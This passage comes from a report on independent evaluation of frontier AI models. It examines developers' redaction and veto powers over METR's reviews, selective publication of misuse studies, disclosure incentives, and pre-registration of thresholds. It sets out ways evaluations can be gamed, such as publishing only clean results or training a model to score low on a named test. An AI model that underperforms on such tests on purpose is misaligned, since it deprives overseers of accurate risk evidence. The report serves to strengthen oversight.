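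Anthropic began with a looser arrangement. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also went through publication review, but with an informal understanding that this was to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic made no changes and agreed to link to METR's report. In March 2026 the formal terms still gave Anthropic a general veto. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, records one change from this process, a minor criticism that METR reworded to reveal less about how Anthropic had scaled up and trained the model. METR wrote that it wanted Anthropic's future publication reviews to cover only redactions.

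Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could still block their review of its August 2026 report or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes that did not alter any conclusion. The reviewers expected different terms for later work, because Anthropic had hired them before it announced its new arrangements for independent evaluators.

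METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, was written with the most editorial freedom. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its own non-public information METR could reveal. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

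| METR's work | Developer's power over the text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Publication review | Checklist details, reasoning extracts and some context removed |
| gpt-oss review, October 2025 | Approval | One comparison with a draft removed |
| Pilot sabotage review, October 2025 | Publication review, informally limited to leaks | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March 2026 | Redaction and veto | One minor criticism reworded |
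| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Redaction of the company's own information | Some supporting details removed |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Redaction and veto | Minor wording and clarifications |
| Assessment of AI research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The November assessment had the heaviest redactions, even though it was done under one of the more liberal agreements. It drew on much deeper access than the earlier reviews, and an evaluator that sees more confidential information has more to leave out. With better access, the evaluator learns more, but the public may see a smaller share of the reasons for its conclusions.

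Developers have let METR publish serious criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and wrote that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and advised readers to use the original.

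A developer can improve its published record by fixing problems before the review appears. An earlier version of METR's first Anthropic review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. Reviews are meant to prompt such fixes, but someone who reads only the final version will overestimate how good the company's first attempt was, and perhaps how well it would do without a reviewer.

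METR did not report that a developer had changed a conclusion in any of these cases. This record is encouraging, but it includes only reports published on METR's website, so it would leave out any review that a company had blocked.

METR also discloses restraint that it exercised without being asked. For the Frontier Risk Report, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting conspicuous comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR explained that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies. Most editors would also cut a claim they could not defend, but an evaluator with less to lose might have looked harder for supporting evidence.

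### One clean result out of several

Suppose a developer commissions three studies of the same model, each as good as the study in the worked example, and publishes a clean result if it gets one. It keeps the other results private, and outsiders do not know the other studies exist.

A single study misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of three independent studies misses it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A harmless model gets at least one clean result almost every time. For *k* studies, the chance of danger after one published clean result is

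P(danger | clean result published) = 0.2(1 − 0.8ᵏ) / [0.2(1 − 0.8ᵏ) + 0.8(1 − 0.1ᵏ)].

With three studies this comes to 0.0976 / 0.8968, or about 11%. With ten it is about 18%, only slightly below the 20% chance before any testing. More studies bring the figure closer to 20%, because a developer that tries often enough can get a clean result for any model. The published report looks the same however many studies were run, and its evaluator may have done excellent work.

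At a 5% chance of danger, a release can be justified only if the harm would be no more than 18 times the benefit. That limit falls to about 8 times at 11% and about 4.5 times at 18%.

The hidden results could raise or lower the estimated risk. If all three studies were clean and the developer had published them all, the chance that the model is dangerous would be only about 0.3%. If two of the three had found danger, it would be about 78%. A reader who sees one clean report and doesn't know how many studies there were cannot tell these situations apart.

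Studies of the same model are rarely independent. Two evaluators may use the same public benchmark or the same weak method of elicitation, and so tend to miss the same dangers. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that all the studies give the same result with probability *c* and are independent otherwise. In the formula, *c* × 0.2 + (1 − *c*)(1 − 0.8ᵏ) then replaces 1 − 0.8ᵏ, and *c* × 0.9 + (1 − *c*)(1 − 0.1ᵏ) replaces 1 − 0.1ᵏ.

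| Studies commissioned | Independent (*c* = 0) | Partly correlated (*c* = 0.5) | Always alike (*c* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| 3 | 11% | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% | 5% |

Selective publication does less harm when studies' results are correlated, because a developer gains nothing by repeating a study that always gives the same answer. But correlation also makes repeating studies less useful when the developer publishes every result. Three published clean results would lower the chance of danger to 0.3% if the studies were independent, to about 3% if they were partly correlated, and to no less than 5% if they always agreed. Using varied evaluators is therefore valuable when the developer publishes everything, but risky when it can choose which results to publish.

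Selective reporting can also happen within a single study. An evaluator may test several versions of a model, or try several ways of prompting it, and the developer may then have a say in which results appear. This can happen even without a veto if nobody wrote down beforehand which result would count.

### Two measured cases

Selective reporting is hard to measure because it requires the unpublished results. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has them, because companies that want to sell a drug must submit their trials to it, including the disappointing ones. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the results published in medical journals.

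The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and researchers published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable, and their fate was very different:

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

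Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) seemed to favour the drug tested. In the FDA's files, 51% of trials were favourable. On average, the drugs looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the full set of trials. Turner and colleagues could not establish whether the companies had failed to submit the unfavourable trials or the journals had rejected them.

Pooled over all its trials, each antidepressant still did better than a placebo. A selective record can therefore exaggerate a claim that is basically true, and a biased set of AI risk studies might likewise describe a model that really is fairly safe. Nobody can repeat this comparison for AI, because no regulator holds a complete set of AI misuse studies. Counting only unpublished reports would also miss cases like the 11 antidepressant trials that were published as if they were positive, which hid what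 they had shown.

The second case, from AI, is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers could test many private variants of a model there and then publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

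Some of the advantage is luck. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points above the variants' true level. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, and the copies received different scores, with several other models ranked between them.

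Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard, so they too had an interest in the result. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis and argued that it is not unfair for one developer to choose to submit more tests than another. Developers can also legitimately use private testing to learn which variant people prefer. A lucky score should fade once the released model collects enough new votes, but someone who sees only the winning score on launch day cannot tell how much of it is luck.

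The same arithmetic applies to a misuse study, except that the developer would want the lowest score instead of the highest. If ten equally capable versions take a biology test with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the lowest score will be about 4.6 points too low on average. That error could easily put a model below an expert baseline that it actually exceeds. Later votes can correct a mistake on a leaderboard, but nobody can reverse a decision to publish a model's weights.

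### What silence shows

If a developer publishes only clean results, and everyone knows that it commissioned exactly one study, a missing report means that the study flagged the model as dangerous. In the original table of 1,000 models, the study flagged 240, of which 160 were dangerous. The chance that a model with no report is dangerous is therefore 160 / 240, or about 67%.

Now suppose that half of all models never get a study, and that outsiders cannot tell which. Of the 500 unstudied models, 100 are dangerous. Of the 500 studied ones, the study flags 80 dangerous models and 40 harmless ones, and the developers keep quiet about all 120. There are then 620 models with no published result, and 180 of them are dangerous:

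P(danger | silence) = (100 + 80) / (500 + 120) ≈ 29%.

If a developer publishes no findings, outsiders who know it commissioned a study would raise their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 67%. Outsiders who don't know whether there was a study would raise theirs only to 29%. If nine in ten models went without a study, that second estimate would be about 21%, barely above the original 20%.

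#### Why bad news should come out, and why it often doesn't

Economists have studied this problem for sellers who know more than their customers. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) set out the unravelling argument, which shows that under certain conditions these sellers will reveal everything without being forced to.

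Suppose products have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each seller can prove its score at no cost. If nobody discloses anything, buyers assume every product scores 50. Sellers with scores above 50 then gain by disclosing them. Buyers notice that only the lower half hasn't disclosed, and assume those products score 25. Sellers with scores between 25 and 50 now gain by disclosing, and buyers assume the rest score 12.5. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing.

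If readers assumed the worst about any AI developer that kept quiet, every developer with a tolerable result would publish it without being forced to. But this depends on readers knowing that the developer has results. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that when buyers are unsure whether a seller has information, a company with bad news can pass for one that has no news.

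In the same example, suppose that half of the sellers have never measured their quality. Buyers cannot treat silence as proof of a low score, because many silent sellers are simply ignorant. The unravelling then stops at a score *x* where a seller gains exactly as much from silence as from disclosure. This happens when *x* equals the average quality of everyone who is silent:

*x* = [0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (*x*/100) × (*x*/2)] / [0.5 + 0.5 × (*x*/100)].

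The solution is a cut-off of about 41. Sellers that know their score is below 41 keep quiet, and buyers treat them as if they had scored 41. If only one seller in ten did not know its score, the cut-off would fall to about 24. Sellers with low scores can stay silent because buyers cannot tell them apart from sellers that don't know their score, so more low scores go undisclosed when there are more such sellers.

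AI evaluation is much closer to Dye's case than to the original one, because evaluators usually have to keep even the existence of their work secret. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with and when the evaluation will take place, and they refer to it by a codename. This is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but it also means that outsiders would not know if a study had gone unreported.

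In the Frontier Risk Report exercise, too, companies could leave at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, and METR would not have announced their departure. Four companies stayed to the end, but outsiders cannot know whether another began and then left, or why. METR acknowledged that the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability. The four may have joined only because they had this option, and an exercise that companies can leave unannounced is probably better than none.

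The agreement for the Opus 4.6 review in March 2026 shows an easy way to fix this. Anthropic could veto publication, but it let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had not appeared. Using the veto would therefore have moved readers from the 29% case towards the 67% case.

Unravelling also depends on timing. A missing report is a bad sign only once it is overdue, and the gpt-oss review shows that an ordinary report can arrive months after the release. In the last weeks before a developer publishes weights, most studies will be unpublished, whatever their findings. A developer that wants credit for openness would have to announce the study and a publication date before the release, roughly as medical researchers do through study registries.

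Even a developer with favorable findings can have reason not to publish a report, because it may reveal trade secrets or help attackers. The more plausible these reasons are, the less readers can conclude from a decision not to publish, and a developer with unfavorable findings can give the same reasons.

### What staff may tell evaluators

Evaluators learn much from talking to a developer's staff, but a clause about reviewing the final report does not cover what employees may say in those conversations. An employee who regards talking to an evaluator as part of the job may still disclose something that the company's rules forbid sharing. If the company then disciplines the employee, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was enforcing a genuine rule or punishing an inconvenient disclosure.

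An employee who is unsure what the rules allow has a strong reason to tell an evaluator less, or to have a lawyer review each answer first. Nobody would record the missing information as a redaction, because it would never reach the evaluator.

During METR's 2025 work at Anthropic, the company answered a list of questions about how it trained and tested its models. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether the company had misrepresented anything. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Interviews like these are of little use if employees fear losing their jobs for what they say. Developers could reduce that fear by writing down which subjects staff may discuss with evaluators,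 and by letting someone outside the employee's management chain settle doubtful cases.

### Hazardous detail and secrets

Developers can have good reason to keep parts of a misuse study private. OpenAI worked out how to retrain gpt-oss for biology and hacking to find the worst that someone could do with it. It gave its reviewers a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and that description would save an attacker time and money. If a study describes an attack on a hosted model, the developer can block the attack before publishing. But a developer can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the reason for withholding a method is stronger and lasts longer.

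The risk of helping an attacker is rarely a reason to withhold the result. Saying whether a model reached a threshold gives an attacker very little useful information. If the model did reach it and the developer keeps the weights private, the attacker cannot use them. If the developer releases the weights anyway, the public has a particularly strong claim to know the result. A developer can therefore withhold the details that could help an attacker and still publish the study's scope, the score, the threshold and the evaluator's conclusion.

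Protecting commercial secrets is a weaker reason for redaction from the public's point of view, although a company that could not protect them would probably admit no evaluators. In practice, commercial and safety reasons overlap. Anthropic described its redactions in the November 2026 assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who fears a race to build more powerful AI would call that a safety reason, but it also protects Anthropic from competition, and outsiders cannot tell which consideration decided a particular cut.

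An evaluator who has seen the full text can at least check the developer's reasons for redacting it. Anthropic asked METR to do this for Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, using four criteria: how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were accurate, whether the cuts struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they were material to any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions reasonable. However, one group of redactions covered how much more capable the newer models were than the older ones. METR considered these important to its own view and recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. The final version of the report included some of this information.

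In the Opus 4.6 report, METR examined five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought the safety label should also have mentioned operational security, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These objections were minor, but without such a check a company could withhold any embarrassing paragraph by labelling it a trade secret.

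#### Stating whether redactions matter

METR now puts a redaction summary near the start of many reports. It states whether the developer removed anything and whether the conclusions depend on what was removed. Without revealing the developer's secrets, this lets readers tell a report that is missing a few technical details from one that is missing its main argument.

A reviewer's statement about redactions depends on the reviewer's judgement of which ones matter. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR noted a redaction explicitly only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this decision subjective. The companies also removed several interesting details that supported the main claims. METR did not flag these, so a reader who would have given them more weight could not know they existed.

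In the November 2026 assessment, METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, which is better than an unmarked omission, but they still have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

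Cotra argues that a field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. When the evidence is private, other researchers cannot find the mistakes in it or learn how to weigh similar evidence next time. This is a serious objection even if the evaluator is honest and competent. A partial answer would be to let a second evaluator that had no part in the first study read the full version and publish its own verdict. Both evaluators could still miss the same things, but the public would no longer depend on one organisation's opinion of what mattered.

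Reviews published under redaction-only terms can still reveal things that a company left out of its own account. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published with the assessment under the same redaction terms. In it, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but, unlike the company, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

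*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but it left out how close to two the company thought the factor might be.

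## Fixing questions and thresholds in advance

OpenAI judged GPT-2 by its level of credibility in August 2019 and by the increase over the previous model in November. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it had chosen either comparison before seeing the results. Pre-registration is meant to remove this doubt. Before testing starts, the developer and the evaluator write down what they will test, how they will analyse it and what result would count as dangerous, and they file the document where they cannot quietly change it. For a study between release stages, they can also write down how the developer will respond to each possible result.

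### Writing the plan

Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026), in *PREP-Eval*, give a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations. The evaluators settle their goals, design and project plan, and register these before they collect the data. At the end they add a final report to the registration and explain each departure from the plan. A plan for an open-weight release needs more detail than most, because it also has to settle the release decision. Here is an invented one, for a developer that already hosts a model and is thinking of publishing the weights:

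| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model help novices with a set of harmless laboratory tasks, compared with internet access alone? |
| Model version | The exact weights the developer intends to publish, retrained so that they do not refuse |
| Attacker | A novice with eight weeks and no expert help |
| Measure | Share of participants who finish all the tasks |
| Threshold | Twice the share in the internet-only group |
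| Analysis | Ratio of the two shares with a 95% confidence interval, counting dropouts as failures |
| Stopping rule | 1,000 participants, and no look at the results before the last one finishes |
| Publication | Full results within 30 days, and before any release of the weights |
| Decision | Publish the weights only if the whole interval lies below the threshold; otherwise hold them |

The entry on the model version prevents a developer from testing one model and releasing another. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version an evaluator examined, and that an update needs a new review. If the weights are open, it is easy to check that the released model is the registered one. The developer can register a hash of the weights, a short string of characters that is computed from the file and changes if the file does. Anyone who downloads the model can then compute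 its hash and compare it with the registered one.

The stopping rule matters because results fluctuate as they come in, and an evaluator who watches them can stop when they look reassuring. In a test where evaluators attack the model, the rule would set a minimum number of attempts, so that they don't give up early and report that they found nothing.

The last entry determines who has to prove what. A developer could instead promise to hold back the weights if the study finds a statistically significant increase in success. Small or careless studies seldom find one, so under that rule a developer does better with a weak study. In the plan above, the developer may publish only if

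upper confidence limit of (*p*ₘ / *p*ᵢ) < 2,

where *p*ₘ is the share of participants who succeed with the model and *p*ᵢ the share who succeed with the internet alone. A small study gives a wide interval, which will probably extend above 2 even if the model is harmless. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking claims that AI agents have made discoveries, uses the mirror image of this rule. There, even the lower confidence limit of an improvement has to reach the smallest gain worth having. In both cases, uncertainty counts against whoever wants to make the claim.

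### Who can check the plan

A plan on a public registry, such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework, has a date that the developer cannot alter. Anyone can compare the plan with the final report, and if no report appears, people know one is missing. Critics can object to a weak test while there is still time to improve it. Carro and colleagues add that such feedback makes it harder to pass off a finished study as a plan, since reviewers may ask for changes.

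A developer that wants to keep its plan confidential during the study can deposit the document with an outside body or publish only its hash. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a comparison of ways to instruct a language model, recorded hashes of all the study's scripts, and the analysis stops if a script no longer matches its hash. A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but outsiders need an independent record of that date.

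A developer could also seal ten plans with different thresholds and later open only the one that its model passed. The body holding the records can prevent this by publishing the number of sealed plans for each model. The protocol in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* gives a team a fixed allowance for error, and every audit the team starts uses up part of it, even if the audit is never finished. Under this protocol, a developer with a total allowance of 20% for missing a dangerous model could run one study that misses 20% of dangerous models, or four that each miss 5%.

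A private note inside the company can still help, because the safety team can point to it if a colleague suggests a more favorable baseline close to launch. But outsiders cannot check the note's contents or date, so it gives them little reason to trust the result more.

Evaluators seem to rarely fix questions and thresholds in advance. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a toolmaker's appeal for funding, reports that *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project on reporting evaluations, checked 635 benchmarks and found the pre-registration field filled in for 0.0% of them. The toolmaker is promoting a remedy, and an empty field may only mean that nobody recorded the plan there, but the practice is evidently rare.

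### OpenAI's unpublished thresholds

OpenAI may have pre-registered its thresholds for gpt-oss, but outsiders could not check. When METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, OpenAI first pointed to its holistic judgement. METR asked again after OpenAI published its paper, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

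The two answers are compatible, since a company can fix numbers in advance and still weigh other evidence before it decides. But METR could not tell whether the numbers had constrained the decision. Confidentiality is a weak explanation for withholding the numbers from METR, which had signed a nondisclosure agreement and had already seen a detailed description of the data OpenAI used to retrain its models for dangerous work.

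The rule matters because o3, the model OpenAI used for comparison, had beaten the expert baseline on three biology tests out of four. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model beats the experts on any one test 80% of the time and a harmless model 20% of the time, that the tests are independent, and that one model in five is dangerous. The meaning of a clean result then depends heavily on how many baselines a model must beat to count as High:

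| Baselines a model must beat | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of four | 97% | 18% | 0.8% |
| At least three of four | 82% | 3% | 4% |
| All four | 41% | 0.2% | 13% |

On these assumptions, a model that beats exactly three baselines has an 80% chance of being dangerous but would still get a clean result under the last rule. Real tests overlap, so the differences would be smaller, and the figures are invented, so they are not evidence about o3. But a company that chooses its rule after seeing such a score can pick one that gives the result it prefers.

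METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and not change them for each new release, but it accepts that this is difficult when new tests are introduced. For example, the troubleshooting test that OpenAI added during the gpt-oss study changed o3's result from three out of four to three out of five. As a compromise, METR proposes that developers update their concrete thresholds regularly and show each update to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses it. This is a modest request, since a developer could meet it without revealing any test questions and could still override a threshold and explain openly why.

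Other companies have been similarly vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most kept discretion over important steps such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider", and some had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. The scores cover what companies wrote, so a company may be more careful in practice. Companies also have a legal reason to stay vague, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, and a precise threshold is easier to violate than a loose one.

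### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Other fields have more experience with registration. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They compared trials published before 2000, none of which were registered before publication, with later trials, which researchers had to register.

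| Main outcome | Before 2000, unregistered | From 2000, registered |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials also found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the trials might have looked like successes.

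Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were on the registry, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. They found some rival explanations unlikely. Researchers compared treatments with placebos about as often in both periods, and nearly all the later trials had some industry support, which should have produced more successes. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes the extra benefit of a new treatment harder to detect, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials.

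The dates in their tables raise a further doubt, because 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, so many probably registered after they had begun. The 8% figure may also be unusually low. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

Psychology has a stricter form of registration called the registered report, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 standard papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard papers.

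Researchers chose which format to use. They may choose registered reports for doubtful ideas or for repeating other people's experiments, which would produce fewer positive results in any format. Registered reports also combine a fixed plan with a promise of publication, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The promise may well matter more, since psychologists who register a plan without it have not reliably reported fewer positive results than those who register nothing, although they tend to use larger samples. If so, a developer that registers its plan but keeps a veto over the report would be leaving out the more important part.

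Unlike the sponsor of a drug trial, a developer that commissions a misuse study hopes to find no effect. If registration works for misuse studies, null results should therefore become rarer. A study with too few participants usually fails to detect an effect, which disappoints a drug trial's sponsor but gives the developer the result it wanted.

### A registered trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a registered trial that had this problem of size. The team, most of whom worked at Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The tasks used non-pathogenic materials and together stood in for a difficult piece of virology. The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use language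 models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group used the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The trial did not concern the release of any one model.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, funded the study along with two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which commented on the design and authorised publication. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the design or how the team carried it out. Still, the Forum had a seat on a board that could have objected to publication, though the public registration provided some protection against that.

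The team registered the trial before participants started. An independent statistician assigned them to groups using a public source of random numbers at preregistered times, so that outsiders could check the assignment. The people who assessed the work did not know who had used a model. The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people (5.2%) did so with the models and five (6.6%) without, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

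If the team had not registered a main outcome, it could have emphasized more alarming results. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. On one of them, among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, a statistically significant difference that Hong and colleagues reported as a secondary result. In analyses they labelled as unplanned, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also found that the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These unplanned results are probably more informative than the main outcome, because so few people achieved it.

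The team registered the study but still made changes. They registered the full statistical plan only after the trial had started, and replaced their original test because so few participants finished. After the laboratory work ended, they cut the required yield for one core task to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They made both changes before they learned who was in which group, so they could not have chosen them to favour one side, and readers can see what changed. The available models also changed during the trial, with participants gaining access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end.

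A registered plan can also be based on a wrong estimate. The team had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the earlier example, if a study detects 36% of dangerous models and has a 5% false alarm rate, a result with no alarm lowers the chance of danger only from 20% to about 14%.

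If a release had depended on this trial, the wording of the decision rule would have determined the outcome. A developer that had promised to withhold the weights only after a significant increase could have released them. Under the hypothetical plan above, it could not have, because the interval's upper end is 2.62, which exceeds the limit of 2. If about 6% of people finish with or without a model, a trial needs roughly 1,000 participants to have an 80% chance of bringing the upper end below 2. If 30% finished, about 150 participants would be enough. Easier tasks would therefore make the trial far cheaper, but success on them would be weaker evidence of danger.

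Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to novices is meaningful. Whether readers find the trial reassuring or worrying therefore depends on whether they think a 1.4-fold increase is tolerable. A threshold registered in advance would at least have shown what increase the decision-makers considered tolerable before they had a result to defend.

### When the plan is wrong or out of date

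A study can follow a careful plan and still measure the wrong thing. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) also compared novices with and without language models, but on biology tasks done at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Both studies may be right about what they measured, and a developer could register whichever design it expected to give a more favorable result. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* notes that registration does not guarantee construct validity, the property of a test that measures what people take it to measure. The remedy is to let the developer's critics comment on the plan before it is final, as reviewers do for a registered report.

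Evaluators also improve their methods during a study, because learning how to bring out a model's abilities takes many attempts, which they cannot all list beforehand. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends pre-registration. To leave room for these attempts, it suggests that evaluators explore with two to five test questions, use most of the rest to refine their prompts and settings, and keep a final 20–30% untouched for the reported result. It also suggests that they log every change and its effect. The guidance concerns automated tests, but the same separation would suit fine-tuning.

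A developer could also refine a misuse test on its previous model, register it, and then run it on the model it wants to release. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for researchers, who would register a study before the model for the final test exists. They would specify which new models qualify and what share of unusable answers would make them discard a model and move on to the next. A developer would have to count refusals separately from unusable answers, or a model that refused often could be excluded from the test.

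The plan also needs a rule for new rival models, since a competitor's release can change the baseline partway through the study, as happened with gpt-oss. The plan could limit the comparison to models available on a stated date. Evaluators can still run later models and keep those results separate from the main result. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an audit of damage by AI agents, named a replacement in advance in case a test model proved unsuitable. It also reported full results for two Claude models run afterwards, but labelled them exploratory and left them out of the main totals.

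A developer could exploit a published threshold by training a model to do badly on the named test, or by picking whichever of several versions happened to score just below the threshold. Registering the hash of one version prevents the developer from choosing among versions, and keeping the questions secret makes it much harder to train for a low score. Secrecy also avoids most of the danger to the public, since an attacker would learn far more from the tests than from a rule such as "three of four expert baselines".

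No plan covers dangers that nobody has thought of, and Stelling and colleagues found that most developers' policies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. Evaluators therefore need time to follow up whatever looks odd. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that researchers declare in advance which analyses test a hypothesis and report everything else as exploratory. It also proposes that they disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot work, because trying another takes so little effort that readers would not otherwise know. In the format that *Registered Reports* describes, researchers similarly report the planned analysis first and disclose any departure from it.

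Developers should let unplanned findings delay a release but not justify one. If an evaluator discovers a dangerous ability that the plan did not mention, the developer should withhold the weights while someone registers and runs a proper test of it. If the planned test finds danger and an unplanned one then suggests a false alarm, the developer should still withhold the weights until a registered test has checked that result. If the model turns out to be safe, the release will have been delayed by some weeks, whereas publishing the weights of a dangerous model because of an unplanned test might be impossible to undo.

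## Separating the evaluator from the developer's money

A registered plan limits what a developer and its evaluator can change after seeing the results, but the developer may still choose and pay the evaluator. An evaluator that hopes for more work can follow the plan exactly while putting little effort into each attack the plan lists. One remedy is for someone else to choose and pay the evaluator. Researchers have tested this in a randomised experiment on pollution auditors, and several proposals and laws would apply parts of the remedy to AI.

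### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for industrial plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the system's many safeguards. Audit team members needed degrees in relevant subjects, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an audit firm for inaccurate reports.

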